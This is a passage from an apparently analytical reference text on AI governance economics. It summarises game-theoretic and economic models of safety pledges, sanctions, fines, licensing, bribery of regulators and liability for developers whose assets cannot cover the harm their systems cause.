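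In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found sanctions at least as effective as rewards, except when a reward was expensive but added much more speed than it cost. At low risk, rewards did not suppress beneficial risk-taking, because rewarders gave way to safe developers, who then gave way to unsafe ones. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when the risk is unknown, which assumes that someone is willing to keep paying for them. When they put rewarders and punishers in one population, punishers accepted rewards without giving any, and the outcome was close to that with sanctions alone.

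The most effective rewards in this model also increase the developers' total speed, because each gains more speed than it gives up. That could be true of shared knowledge, which the giver keeps, but it is less plausible for shared staff, who can't work for both developers at once.

### Pledges that developers may refuse

Rewards avoid over-regulation but are weaker than sanctions in most of the dilemma zone. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to keep the strength of sanctions without punishing beneficial risk-taking. In their model, each of two developers may offer before a race to work safely in every round, and an agreement exists only if both offer. A developer that refuses may work unsafely without punishment, but one that enters an agreement and then works unsafely is sanctioned.

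The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers a pledge? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger | Yes | Safe under an agreement, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | The same, but sanctions a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Cheater | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

Pledging lowers a developer's payoff by ε per round, because the developer gives up other options. The sanction for breaking a pledge has the same two parameters as before. It slows the cheater by s_β and, under peer enforcement, the punisher by s_α. In the institutional version, a body outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, imposes the sanction. No competitor has to slow itself down to punish another, so this version omits both s_α and the punishing pledger. It also omits the institution's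 enforcement costs.

In a short race with s = 1.5, Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with sanctions on all unsafe work. For peer enforcement, they focused on a sanction that places a low burden on the enforcer (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) and one that places a high burden (s_α = 1, s_β = 1).

| Zone | Sanctions on all unsafe work | Sanctions only for broken pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, p_r below 0.33 | If sanctions are cheap, safe development displaces beneficial risk-taking in a large part of the zone | Unsafe development dominates, mostly by open risk-takers |
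| Dilemma, 0.33 to 0.78 | If sanctions are expensive, unsafe development remains common in a large part of the zone | Safe development dominates, led by punishing pledgers at lower risks and independent safe developers at higher ones |
| High risk, above 0.78 | Safe development dominates | Safe development dominates, mostly by independent safe developers |

The researchers then varied both sanction parameters. At p_r = 0.6, pledges led to less unsafe development than universal sanctions for most combinations of the two parameters. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe development dominated under both arrangements. Pledges therefore have the greatest advantage over universal sanctions in the lower part of the dilemma zone and at low risk.

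Institutional enforcement produced a similar pattern. If the institution cuts every unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, unsafe developers become slower than safe ones, so safety prevails however low the risk. If it sanctions only developers who broke an agreement, those who take risks openly keep their speed and can still prevail when risk is low. Halving the speed reduction to 0.5 lessened over-regulation when all unsafe developers were sanctioned, but it also weakened the results in the dilemma zone.

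### Why the regulator need not know the risk

Developers in the dilemma zone have a reason to sign a pledge, even though refusing carries no sanction, because pledgers work safely only with partners who also sign. The earnings below are again in units of B/W, leave out the cost of pledging, and assume that a pledger that switches to unsafe work runs the same risk as its rival.

| | Rival pledges and keeps its word | Rival refuses |
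|---|---|---|
| **Pledge and keep one's word** | 1/2 | s(1 − p_r)/2 |
| **Refuse and work unsafely** | s(1 − p_r)/2 | s(1 − p_r)/2 |

Three of the four entries are identical because, if either developer refuses to pledge, both work unsafely and split the prize. Pledging therefore changes a developer's earnings only when its partner also pledges, and it raises them if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p_r)/2, which is also the condition under which safe development is better for the group. With s = 1.5, two pledgers average 0.5, compared with 0.675 for two risk-takers at p_r = 0.1 and 0.3 at p_r = 0.6. Developers would refuse at the lower risk and sign at the higher one, and the regulator would not have to tell them which case they were in.

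If pledgers stayed safe even against developers that refuse to pledge, the threshold would return to 0.78. The threat to race keeps developers from benefiting by refusing, while the sanction only deters them from breaking an agreement.

The cost of pledging raises the threshold for signing. If developers pay ε only when an agreement stands, and ε is a tenth of the prize per round, they sign above p_r = 0.47 instead of 0.33. Between those values, they continue to develop unsafely, although safe development without the cost of pledging would be better for them. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep agreements simple.

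The regulator still has to define safe work, recognise a breach and set the sanction, which must be larger when unsafe work is much faster. Developers also need information about the risk to decide whether to pledge. In the model, they learn it by comparing results over many races, but an industry that races only once would have to rely on its own forecasts. If companies are more optimistic than the evidence justifies, they will refuse pledges they should sign.

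Han and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also cooperate more when they can make commitments. But everyone in those experiments knows which behaviour is best for the group. The race model has to work when nobody knows this in advance, a condition those experiments do not test.

### When a pledge does not bind

If nobody can enforce the agreement (s_β = 0), a cheater can promise safety, work unsafely and win against a partner that keeps its promise. The cheater then averages s(1 − p_r) and the honest developer gets nothing, as in the race without any rules. At p_r = 0.6, the cheater earns 0.6, twice what it would get by openly refusing to commit, because the false pledge keeps its rival slow.

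Han and colleagues therefore treat enforcement as essential. They distinguish their proposal from soft law, meaning codes of conduct and similar standards that governments do not directly enforce. Developers in the model can stay out, but those that join accept a real penalty for breaking the agreement. By this standard, a company's public statement that it takes safety seriously is only an announcement. The White House accord of September 2026 is close to an announcement too, because breaking it carries no legal penalty.

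The sanction must make a cheater slower than a safe developer, or the cheater still wins. If an institution always detects breaches, the slowdown s_β must be greater than s − 1, where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. The slowdown must therefore exceed 0.5 when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and 2 when it is three times as fast. Imperfect detection raises the requirement. If the institution catches a cheater in a share m of rounds and slows it only in those rounds, the cheater's average speed is about s − m·s_β. With s = 1.5 and s_β = 1, the institution has to catch more than half of all breaches. At m = 0.4, the cheater averages a speed of 1.1 and still takes the whole prize from an honest partner.

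Peer enforcement is also difficult because somebody must volunteer to punish cheaters. In the model, ordinary pledgers leave this to others and benefit from their effort. Han and colleagues also found that cheaters could persist when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, and they suggest damaging a cheater's public reputation as a more effective sanction.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews wider work on commitments and describes another defence. Those who propose an agreement can set the compensation for a breach high enough to deter false partners. It adds that commitments work best when the partners share the cost of arranging them.

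Mistakes complicate all of these defences. A team may break a safety rule by accident, or a rival may misread what it is doing. Han and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to prolonged retaliation, and they leave the modelling of apology and forgiveness to future work.

### From announcement to obligation

Han and colleagues think contracts between developers could make a pledge binding without the substantial legal machinery required for a windfall clause, which is a promise to share enormous AI profits with society. They expect the institution enforcing these contracts to be international, since competitors may be in different countries. They also list weaker existing supports for soft law, such as insurers, research funders and government action against deceptive business practices.

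Action against deception would fit the commitment model well, because it would punish companies that made false promises but not those that made none. Negligence law could affect both. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which courts may then use to judge whether a company was careless. This would give an unenforced commitment some legal force, but a court could apply the same standard to a company that never signed. Companies that openly take risks would then lose their exemption, and the arrangement would come to resemble a penalty for all unsafe development, which over-regulates when risk is low.

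### More than two developers

Han and colleagues analyse agreements between pairs of developers. They expect the same qualitative results in larger groups but leave group commitments to future work. The threat to race may be much less effective in larger groups. Suppose that five developers compete and each pledger works safely only if all five sign. If half of the industry is willing to pledge, a willing developer finds four willing rivals in only one group out of 16, on average. In the other 15, the agreement fails and everybody works unsafely.

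The pledgers could instead go ahead without those who refuse. A single outsider could then work unsafely and take the prize from all of them. The agreement would need either nearly everyone to join or a penalty for those who stay outside, and that penalty would remove the freedom to refuse.

### When outsiders bear the harm

In this model, developers make the right choice about whether to pledge because a disaster would destroy their own winnings. Han and colleagues expect AI risk to fall mainly on developers or users, but harm to users affects a company's choice only if the users sue or stop buying.

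Suppose that unsafe work by both developers leads to one disaster with probability p_r, which destroys the prize and also costs the public an amount D. Counting everyone's gains and losses equally, safety is better for society when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + D/B)

With s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.17 if the public harm equals the prize and 0.03 if the harm is nine times the prize. Developers consider only their own losses, so they still refuse to pledge when p_r is below 0.33. If a disaster harms the public but leaves the developers' winnings untouched, two unsafe developers average 0.75 each at every level of p_r, and developers never gain by pledging.

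Developers' freedom to refuse a commitment is a serious weakness once harm to the public is counted. At p_r = 0.1 and with public harm of nine times the prize, two unsafe developers still average 0.675 each, but their gains only just cover the expected damage to everyone else. Two safe developers would produce a total gain of 1 per round. A sanction on all unsafe work would therefore be justified, although it looked like over-regulation when only the effects on developers were counted.

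## At what level of risk should fines give way to licensing?

Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, compare fines and licensing in a general model of innovation, with examples from genetically modified seeds, medicines and financial derivatives. They conclude that as harm becomes more likely, regulation should move from laissez-faire to fines and then to strict licensing. In their model, licensing is worth having only because there is a limit to what a firm can pay in fines.

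### Research first, regulation later

The model has one firm, which already sells a familiar product whose profit and social value are set to zero. The firm can invest in research to look for something better. Research that succeeds with probability I costs cI²/2, so each further increase in the chance of success costs more than the last.

After a success, the firm can use the innovation at any scale a from 0 to 1, and it earns πa. With probability h the innovation is harmful, and society loses w_b·a. Otherwise society gains w_g·a, where w_g is larger than π because customers benefit too. Both w_b and w_g include the firm's profit, so if π and w_b are both 1, a harmful innovation at full scale earns the firm 1 and everyone else loses 2.

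A firm that succeeds learns immediately whether its innovation is harmful, but the regulator has to investigate. The investigation produces conclusive evidence with probability d and otherwise reveals nothing. The order of events differs between the regimes.

| Step | Fines | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator announces a fine for each scale of harmful use | The regulator announces a lenient or a strict rule |
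| 2 | The firm invests in research and, if it succeeds, learns whether the innovation is harmful | The same |
| 3 | The firm chooses a scale and uses the innovation | The firm applies for permission |
| 4 | Society gains or loses | The regulator investigates, then permits or refuses |
| 5 | The regulator investigates and fines any harm it can prove | The firm uses the innovation if it has permission |

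A firm that needs a licence always applies for full scale because profit grows with scale. A lenient regulator refuses only if it has proof of harm, so it permits a harmful innovation with probability 1 − d, the chance that it lacks that proof. A strict regulator permits only what it can prove to be beneficial, so it blocks a beneficial innovation with the same probability. When d is 1, the two rules lead to the same decisions.

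### Average and marginal deterrence

Rules influence what a firm does with a harmful innovation once it has one, which economists call marginal deterrence. Rules also reduce the profit a firm can expect from research, so it does less research and finds fewer innovations, both harmful and beneficial. Immordino and colleagues call this average deterrence. Because the firm has to decide on its research before it knows which kind of innovation it will find, a penalty aimed only at harmful innovations also prevents some beneficial ones.

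The firm's best choice of I is its expected profit from a success divided by c. The regimes without fines, with π = 1, c = 5 and h = d = 0.5, compare as follows.

| Regime | Expected profit from a success | Chance that research succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | π | 20% |
| Lenient licensing | (1 − dh)π | 15% |
| Strict licensing | (1 − h)dπ | 5% |

If w_g is 4, a planner who controlled both the research and its use would choose a 40% chance of success and use only the beneficial results. Even without any rules, the firm does half as much research because it ignores what its customers would gain, and average deterrence widens this gap.

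Immordino and colleagues cite a 1978 study of medicines by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas as evidence that the effect is real. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, which tightened its rules in 1962, and about threefold in the United Kingdom. The study concluded that regulation contributed to the American slowdown. But a count of new drugs can't show whether patients lost out, since some of the missing drugs may have been useless or dangerous.

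### Why the best fine tolerates some harm

In this model, a regulator who can set any fine should usually not make all harmful use unprofitable. The best schedule has no fine up to a chosen scale and a prohibitive fine above it, so that a firm with a harmful innovation uses it at exactly that scale. For example, a seed company might sell a less profitable variety instead of the most dangerous one.

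With the same numbers as before and w_b = 1, the regulator's options at h = 0.5 are as follows.

| Scale of harmful use left unpunished | Chance that research succeeds | Expected social value of a success | Expected welfare after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete deterrence) | 10% | 2.00 | 0.175 |
| 0.67 (best fine) | 17% | 1.67 | 0.208 |
| 1 (laissez-faire) | 20% | 1.50 | 0.200 |

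Complete deterrence makes each success more valuable but halves the number of successes compared with laissez-faire. Allowing some harmful use rewards research, but society suffers the harm. A direct research subsidy might provide the same incentive with less harm, but Immordino and colleagues leave subsidies out because a different authority usually grants them.

The best scale to leave unpunished is

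a* = [(1 − h)/h] × (w_g − w_b − π)/(2w_b + π)

It shrinks as harm becomes more likely. At low h the formula gives a value above 1, which means that the regulator should not restrict the firm at all. Setting a* equal to 1 gives the level of risk up to which laissez-faire is best:

h = (w_g − w_b − π)/(w_g + w_b)

Above this level, fines are best if their size is unlimited. Licensing never does better, because a regulator can only grant or refuse a license, whereas it can use a fine to steer the firm to any scale. The firm never pays the fine, since the threat alone keeps it at a*.

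### When the firm cannot pay enough

To hold the firm at a*, the fine for going further must be at least π(1 − a*)/d. Dividing by d makes up for the harm the regulator fails to prove. In the example with d = 0.5, the minimum fine is 0.67 at h = 0.5 but 1.67 at h = 0.8, which is more than the innovation can earn.

Immordino and colleagues therefore cap the fine at the highest possible profit, π. A firm that ignores the rules and uses a harmful innovation at full scale then keeps its profit with probability 1 − d and loses all of it otherwise. Its expected profit is π(1 − d), so the regulator can't push it below a scale of 1 − d. Fines lose their full effect when a* falls to that scale, which happens at

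h = (w_g − w_b − π)/(w_g + w_b − d(2w_b + π))

Beyond this point, fines and lenient licensing are equally good. With d = 0.5, the highest possible fine makes the firm use a harmful innovation at half scale, while lenient licensing lets it use the innovation at full scale half the time. Expected profit, expected harm and the amount of research are the same in both cases.

This tie depends on harm being proportional to scale. If doubling the scale more than doubles the harm, constant use at half scale does less harm, and fines are better. If even a small release does most of the damage, as when outsiders can copy a dangerous AI model once it is released, lenient licensing is better because it sometimes prevents the release altogether. In an earlier version of the model, presented in *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2009), lenient licensing replaced fines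 outright as risk rose, so the ranking of these two regimes is not very secure.

At still higher risk, strict licensing takes over, because it lets no harmful innovation through.

### A worked example

With w_g = 4, w_b = 1, π = 1 and d = 0.5, laissez-faire is best up to h = 2/5 = 0.40. Fines are then the single best regime up to h = 2/3.5, or about 0.57, above which they tie with lenient licensing.

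The switch to strict licensing, at about 0.81, is this reference's own calculation from the published welfare formulas. Lenient and strict licensing are equally good when

(1 − dh)[2((1 − h)w_g − h·w_b) − π + dh(2w_b + π)] = (1 − h)²d²(2w_g − π)

With these values, the equation reduces to 2.5h² − 8.5h + 5.25 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.811.

The same formulas show how much is at stake in the choice of regime. The figures below are expected welfare with c = 5.

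| h | Laissez-faire | Fines capped at profit | Lenient licensing | Strict licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 (no fine) | 0.477 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | −0.200 | −0.036 | −0.036 | 0.002 |

At h = 0.5, the three milder regimes yield nearly the same benefit, and strict licensing would give up almost four fifths of it. At h = 0.9, strict licensing yields little more than the 0 from a complete ban, but it still does best because the milder regimes do net harm.

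These switches come at surprisingly high levels of risk because, in this example, a beneficial innovation does four times as much good as a harmful one does harm. Few people would want a regulator to permit products that have a 70% chance of being harmful whenever the tests are inconclusive. If harmful innovations do more damage, the switches come at much lower levels of risk.

| w_b | Laissez-faire best up to | Fines lose their full effect at | Strict licensing best above |
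|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3 | never best | from the start | 0.63 |
| 10 | never best | from the start | 0.35 |
| 40 | never best | from the start | 0.12 |

Laissez-faire is no longer an option once w_b reaches w_g − π, which is 3 here. Immordino and colleagues say that only licensing is then worth choosing, but by their own reasoning, fines at the cap would still do as well as lenient licensing until strict licensing becomes the better choice. They also use a higher w_b to represent a risk-averse society, which gives losses more weight than gains. A fairly small probability of harm would therefore justify strict licensing for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

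American rules for medical devices follow a similar pattern. Most low-risk devices need no approval before sale. Medium-risk ones need a review that usually checks whether they are equivalent to a device already on the market, and the riskiest need evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. Immordino and colleagues take this as support for their model, but the support is weak because almost any theory of regulation would imply more scrutiny for more dangerous products. The device rules don't test the model's distinctive claim that fines do better than any form of prior approval in the middle range.

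### Better evidence favours milder rules

With w_g = 4, w_b = 1 and π = 1 as before, both later switches happen at higher levels of risk if the regulator becomes better at finding evidence.

| d | Laissez-faire best up to | Fines lose their full effect at | Strict licensing best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | never | never |

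The first switch stays at 0.40 because the regulator first wants to restrict the firm at that point, and the fine required there is small. Better evidence makes a capped fine a stronger deterrent, so fines remain fully effective up to a higher level of risk. It also helps a lenient regulator block more of the harmful innovations it would otherwise let through. Strict licensing improves less, though it does block fewer beneficial innovations.

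A regulator with poor tests should therefore switch to strict licensing at a lower level of risk, even though strict licensing then blocks nearly every innovation. At d = 0.2 and h = 0.77, an innovation with inconclusive evidence still has a slightly positive average value of 4 − 5 × 0.77 = 0.15. Lenient licensing nevertheless produces a loss, because the firm expects most of its innovations to be approved and so spends more on research than the results are worth to society.

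In some versions of the model, the firm does more research than the ideal planner would. Immordino and colleagues find this where harm is likely, evidence is poor, and a capped fine or lenient licensing is still the best available regime. It never happens with the numbers used here, because strict licensing becomes the best regime first, but it does happen at w_b = 0.5 and d = 0.2, for h between 0.79 and 0.81.

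### Without costly research, laissez-faire is never best

If the firm can make the new product without any research, average deterrence disappears because there is no research to discourage, and the regulator gains nothing by tolerating harm. With unlimited fines, the regulator should deter all harmful use. With capped fines, it should choose either the highest fine or lenient licensing, both of which reduce harm without reducing innovation. Strict licensing becomes best once h exceeds w_g/(w_g + w_b), which is 0.80 in the example, however good the evidence is.

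Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2006) found in *Norm Flexibility and Private Initiative* that without research, laissez-faire is best only if harm is impossible. In their later model, the case for leaving firms alone at h = 0.3 therefore depends entirely on innovations that nobody has made yet.

Once the firm has paid for its research, the regulator would like to go back on its promise and stop any harmful use. At h = 0.3, laissez-faire yields an expected welfare of 0.40 if the firm trusts that promise. If the firm instead expects the regulator to block every harmful use, its research becomes less likely to succeed (14% instead of 20%), and welfare falls to 0.34. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator keeps its word. Elected governments find that difficult, especially after an accident. Immordino and colleagues note that American and European authorities tightened their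 rules for medicines after thalidomide, a pill for morning sickness, caused thousands of birth defects.

### What if the firm doesn't know either?

Fines work well in this model partly because a successful firm knows whether its innovation is harmful, so the threat of a fine can lead it to hold back only harmful innovations. A developer of a general-purpose AI system may not know before release whether its system is harmful.

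If the firm remains ignorant, a fine capped at profit can no longer stop a release. The firm expects to earn π and pay at most dhπ, which is always less, so it releases at full scale. The fine's only effect would be to discourage research. Licensing would work as before, because the regulator's investigation produces information that the firm lacks. In the example with d = 0.5, fines would not be the best regime at any level of risk. Laissez-faire would be best up to about h = 0.47, lenient licensing from there to 0.81, and strict licensing above that. At h = 0.7, lenient licensing would yield 0.068 and the highest fine only 0.023.

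This changes the answer for AI more than any of the extensions that Immordino and colleagues consider. Fines suit dangers that developers understand better than the regulator does. Where developers know as little as the regulator, licensing is useful mainly because it requires somebody to run the tests. A large enough fine could also lead an ignorant firm to test its own product, a possibility that this simple calculation leaves out.

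### Evidence before and after release

Immordino and colleagues give the regulator the same chance of finding evidence in every regime to isolate the effect of the rules on research. In Shavell's earlier comparison of regulation and liability, discussed in the next section, knowledge and the ability to enforce penalties can differ between regimes.

In practice, evidence usually improves after release. Suppose the regulator finds conclusive evidence with probability 0.3 before release and 0.8 afterwards. Fines would then remain fully effective up to h = 0.77, and above that level they would still do better than lenient licensing. Strict licensing would become the best option only above h = 0.92.

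But evidence can also get worse after release. Investigators may be unable to trace a cyber-attack to the AI system that helped to plan it, even though a laboratory test could have revealed that ability beforehand. If the probabilities are 0.8 before release and 0.3 afterwards, lenient licensing beats fines from about h = 0.60, and strict licensing becomes the best option at 0.90. The place of fines in the sequence therefore depends on whether harm is easier to predict before release or to prove afterwards.

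Courts may also let guilty firms go, since they presume innocence. In one published extension, a court wrongly clears a harmful innovation with some probability. This has the same effect as lowering d for fines alone. If courts clear one harmful innovation in five, fines in the worked example lose their full effect at 0.53 instead of 0.57, and lenient licensing becomes strictly better from about 0.55.

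If every regime except laissez-faire requires an investigation at a fixed cost, laissez-faire remains best up to a somewhat higher level of risk. The model leaves out losses from delay, which arise mainly under licensing because every product has to wait for its review.

### One firm or several

The model has only one firm, so it leaves out races between competitors. Immordino and colleagues discuss patent races briefly and argue that competition makes firms invest more in research, much as a higher profit would. They therefore raise π and find that all three switches move to lower levels of risk. If π doubles to 2 in the worked example, the switches come at 0.20, 0.33 and 0.73. Research needs less encouragement when firms are already eager to do it, so the regulator can concentrate on preventing harm. Government subsidies for research would have the same effect.

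If companies are already investing heavily in AI, this supports stricter rules for it than for a neglected field such as new antibiotics. But a higher π captures only the extra research, not the pressure to skip safety work and finish first. A later section covers models in which one firm's disaster also harms its rivals.

### Officials who take bribes

Immordino and colleagues assume a regulator that cares only about the public. De Chiara and Manna (2022), in *Corruption, regulation, and investment incentives*, keep the distinction between lenient and strict licensing but let the official who examines the product hide her findings. She can't forge evidence, only claim that the investigation was inconclusive. The licensing rule therefore determines what she can offer a firm in exchange for a bribe.

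Under lenient licensing, an inconclusive report leads to approval. An official who has proof of harm can hide it in return for a share of the profit. If every official is corrupt, every product reaches the market. The firm pays for some of its approvals, but it still does more research than it would under honest officials, because proof of harm no longer keeps its products off the market.

Under strict licensing, an inconclusive report leads to refusal, so hiding proof of harm would not get a product approved. The official instead threatens to hide proof that the product is safe, and the firm pays for an approval it deserves. With this extortion, the same products reach the market as under an honest official, but the firm keeps less of the profit and does less research.

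De Chiara and Manna illustrate this with two industries that differ in how much harm their products may cause.

| | Honest officials | Corrupt officials |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower expected harm** | Lenient licensing is always better | Strict licensing is better if d is at least 0.66 |
| **Higher expected harm** | Lenient licensing is better only if d is above 0.44 | Strict licensing is always better |

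Better evidence favours lenient licensing when officials are honest, as in the 2011 model, but it can favour strict licensing when they are corrupt. Corrupt officials take bribes to hide any harm they find, so better evidence doesn't help keep harmful products off the market under lenient licensing. Under strict licensing, it still leads officials to approve more safe products.

Adding the same kind of corruption to the worked example above lowers the point at which strict licensing overtakes lenient licensing from h = 0.81 to h = 0.70. This assumes that every official is corrupt and that bribes are the same share of profit as in De Chiara and Manna's illustration, which is half under lenient licensing and a quarter under strict licensing, where the firm has some chance of winning an appeal. Fines would still be the better choice up to h = 0.81 if the people who impose them were honest.

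De Chiara and Manna also find that extortion can raise welfare, because it works like a tax on a firm that does too much research. This result depends on their assumption that even approved products do some harm that the firm ignores. In the 2011 model, beneficial innovations help other people and the firm already does too little research under strict licensing, so extortion lowers welfare. At h = 0.9, for example, it would cut the tiny benefit of strict licensing by about a fifth.

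Bribes can include non-cash rewards, and De Chiara and Manna count the promise of a job as one. They cite an investigation by Piller (2018) into doctors who had voted on American drug approvals between 2013 and 2016. Of 107 advisers, 26 later received more than $100,000 in payments or research funding from the makers of those drugs or from competing firms. These payments show how an official could expect a reward without making an explicit deal, though they don't prove that any adviser sold a vote.

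A government could pay officials to report harmful products. To outbid a firm's bribe, it would have to match the firm's whole profit from release, which is hard to imagine for a product worth billions. Such payments matter less under strict licensing, since extortion doesn't change which products reach the market. A tax on new products can make lenient licensing more attractive by discouraging excessive research. In De Chiara and Manna's model, if the tax can depend on the official's report, lenient licensing is always at least as good as strict licensing, because a prohibitive tax on products with inconclusive evidence has the same effect as refusing them.

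Fines are also open to bribery. In the 2006 model by Immordino and colleagues, an official who discovers a serious offence can take a bribe to report a minor one instead. The lawmaker then has to tolerate more harmful conduct, because a firm facing a very high fine would rather bribe the official than avoid the offence. When harm is likely enough, the lawmaker should also raise the lowest fine, because a smaller gap between fines leaves less to gain from a false report. If officials accept even the smallest bribe, fines can no longer steer firms towards less harmful uses and can only discourage research.

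## Is liability enough when harm can exceed what a developer can pay?

Liability does not depend on an official foreseeing the danger or refusing a bribe. But the limit on what a developer can pay weakens damages, just as it weakens fines in Immordino and colleagues' model.

Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four points in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability does better when developers understand the risk better than officials do, because it lets developers choose the precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise every developer. Regulation does better when developers could not pay for all the harm, or when victims might never sue them.

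Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should be the main instrument for regulating AI. They object that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, starts from a vast range of possible harms and derives rules that developers could not satisfy, such as a requirement for data free of errors. In their view, the threat of a lawsuit would push firms to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it when something goes wrong.

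This argument is persuasive for ordinary failures, such as a biased credit score, where the developer knows its system best. It is weaker for catastrophes that developers understand no better than anyone else. Such catastrophes are also the most likely to cause damage exceeding a company's assets, and victims may not know whom to sue, as with an untraceable cyber-attack.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose users and owners already face strict liability. Strict liability makes lawsuits easier to win, but it doesn't help victims recover losses beyond what the developer owns.

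### A developer that cannot pay in full

Suppose an AI system could cause an accident with harm valued at 100. The developer can skip safety testing, do basic testing or do thorough testing. The last two columns show the developer's expected cost, including testing, if it has 50 or 15 available to pay claims.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected cost to society | Cost to a developer with 50 | Cost to a developer with 15 |
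|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Basic | 1 | 5% | 6 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Thorough | 3 | 2% | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |

Thorough testing is best for society. A developer that could pay the full 100 in damages would choose it, but one with 50 would stop at basic testing, and one with 15 wouldn't test at all. Basic testing would cost the poorest developer 1 and save it only 0.75 in expected damages, so its decision to skip it is rational and informed.

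A low chance of being sued has the same effect. If only half of all victims sue successfully, a developer with ample assets faces the expected costs in the column for 50 and stops at basic testing. Courts could double the damages to offset this, but that works only if the developer can pay 200.

A regulator could require thorough testing, but officials may not know which systems are dangerous enough to need it. Suppose half of all systems could do 100 of harm, the other half could do only 40, and officials can't tell them apart. Basic testing is enough for the less dangerous kind, because thorough testing would cost another 2 and prevent only 1.2 of expected harm. Suppose also that half of the developers of each kind could pay in full and half have only 15.

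| Rule | Average expected cost per system |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | 5.50 |
| Basic testing required, no liability | 4.50 |
| Thorough testing required, no liability | 4.40 |
| Basic testing required, plus liability | 4.25 |
| Best possible testing for each system | 4.00 |

Combining a testing requirement with liability does best because the requirement forces poor developers to do at least basic testing, while liability leads rich developers of dangerous systems to test more than required. Officials can also set a lower standard than they would without liability, which reduces unnecessary testing of less dangerous systems.

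These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In that model, regulation fails because the regulator has imperfect information, and liability fails because injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Neither is always better than the other, and using both generally improves on using either alone. In the example, the gain over regulation alone is small, at 0.15 per system, and would be zero if no developer could pay more than 15.

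### Approval, testing and liability for an untried system

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies a similar comparison to an AI system whose effects on outsiders nobody knows in advance. The developer first decides how novel to make the system. More novelty makes it more useful but also makes its harm more uncertain. The developer can then release it to everybody at once or test it on a very small group, which reveals the harm exactly. In a second period, the developer decides whether to sell the system to the whole population.

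The developer charges customers everything the system is worth to them, so it collects the full benefit, but it suffers the harm only as one person among many. Suppose that full release earns 10 and has a 40% chance of causing 50 of harm, of which the developer bears a tenth. The table gives the expected gain or loss from one period of full release.

| | Release without testing | Release after a test has revealed the harm |
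|---|---|---|
| Society | −10 | −40 |
| Developer without liability | 8 | 5 |
| Developer liable up to its revenue | 4 | −5 |
| Developer liable for everything | −10 | −40 |

Mandatory testing alone fails because of the 5 in the second row. The developer learns that its system is harmful and releases it anyway.

Regulatory approval after testing would block that release, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that the developer would still make its systems too novel. For example, a developer might choose between a cautious design that earns 8 and causes no harm, and a novel one that earns 10 and causes harm of 6. The regulator would approve either, since both do more good than harm. Society would prefer the cautious design, which has a net benefit of 8 rather than 4. But the developer bears only 0.6 of the 6 in harm, so it would prefer the novel design, which leaves it with 9.4 rather than 8.

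Under full liability, the developer's gain equals society's in every case, so the developer chooses the right level of novelty, does the right amount of testing and makes the right release decision without any other regulation.

With liability capped at revenue, the developer still withdraws a system that it knows to be harmful, because it would lose its whole revenue of 10 in damages and suffer 5 of the harm itself. But it would release an untested system, because the cap reduces the damages it might owe from 45 to 10. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory testing together with liability. Once testing is compulsory, even capped liability gives the developer the right incentives for its remaining decisions, including how novel to make the system. The regulator doesn't have to approve the release. Testing delays some systems that are safe enough to release at once, but this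 matters little if the test is short.

The recommendation depends heavily on what a test can reveal. If a test only lowers the estimated probability of harm from 40% to 25%, society would still lose 2.5 on average from a release, but a developer with capped liability would expect to gain 6.25 and go ahead.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) revises the three economists' earlier model to allow for such remaining doubt, and changes their advice. In the revised model, capped liability leads to wrong decisions even after testing. Uncapped liability can also fail, because the developer may be more optimistic than society. In the paper's example, a developer that puts the probability of harm at 10% instead of 40% expects to gain 5 from an untested release, even though it would have to pay for all the damage.

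A tax on expected harm, which the developer pays before any harm occurs, could correct for the developer's optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But developers would claim to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator instead limit the number of users during a test and then approve or refuse wider release. This achieves the best outcome in their model, whatever the developer believes.

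Approval succeeds in the newer model but failed in the 2023 one, partly because the newer model leaves out the choice of novelty. The developer has already designed its system, so approval can no longer push it towards an unduly risky design. Neither model combines a choice of design with doubts that remain after testing, but an actual AI company probably faces both. In that case, approval would be useful for the release decision and liability for the design.

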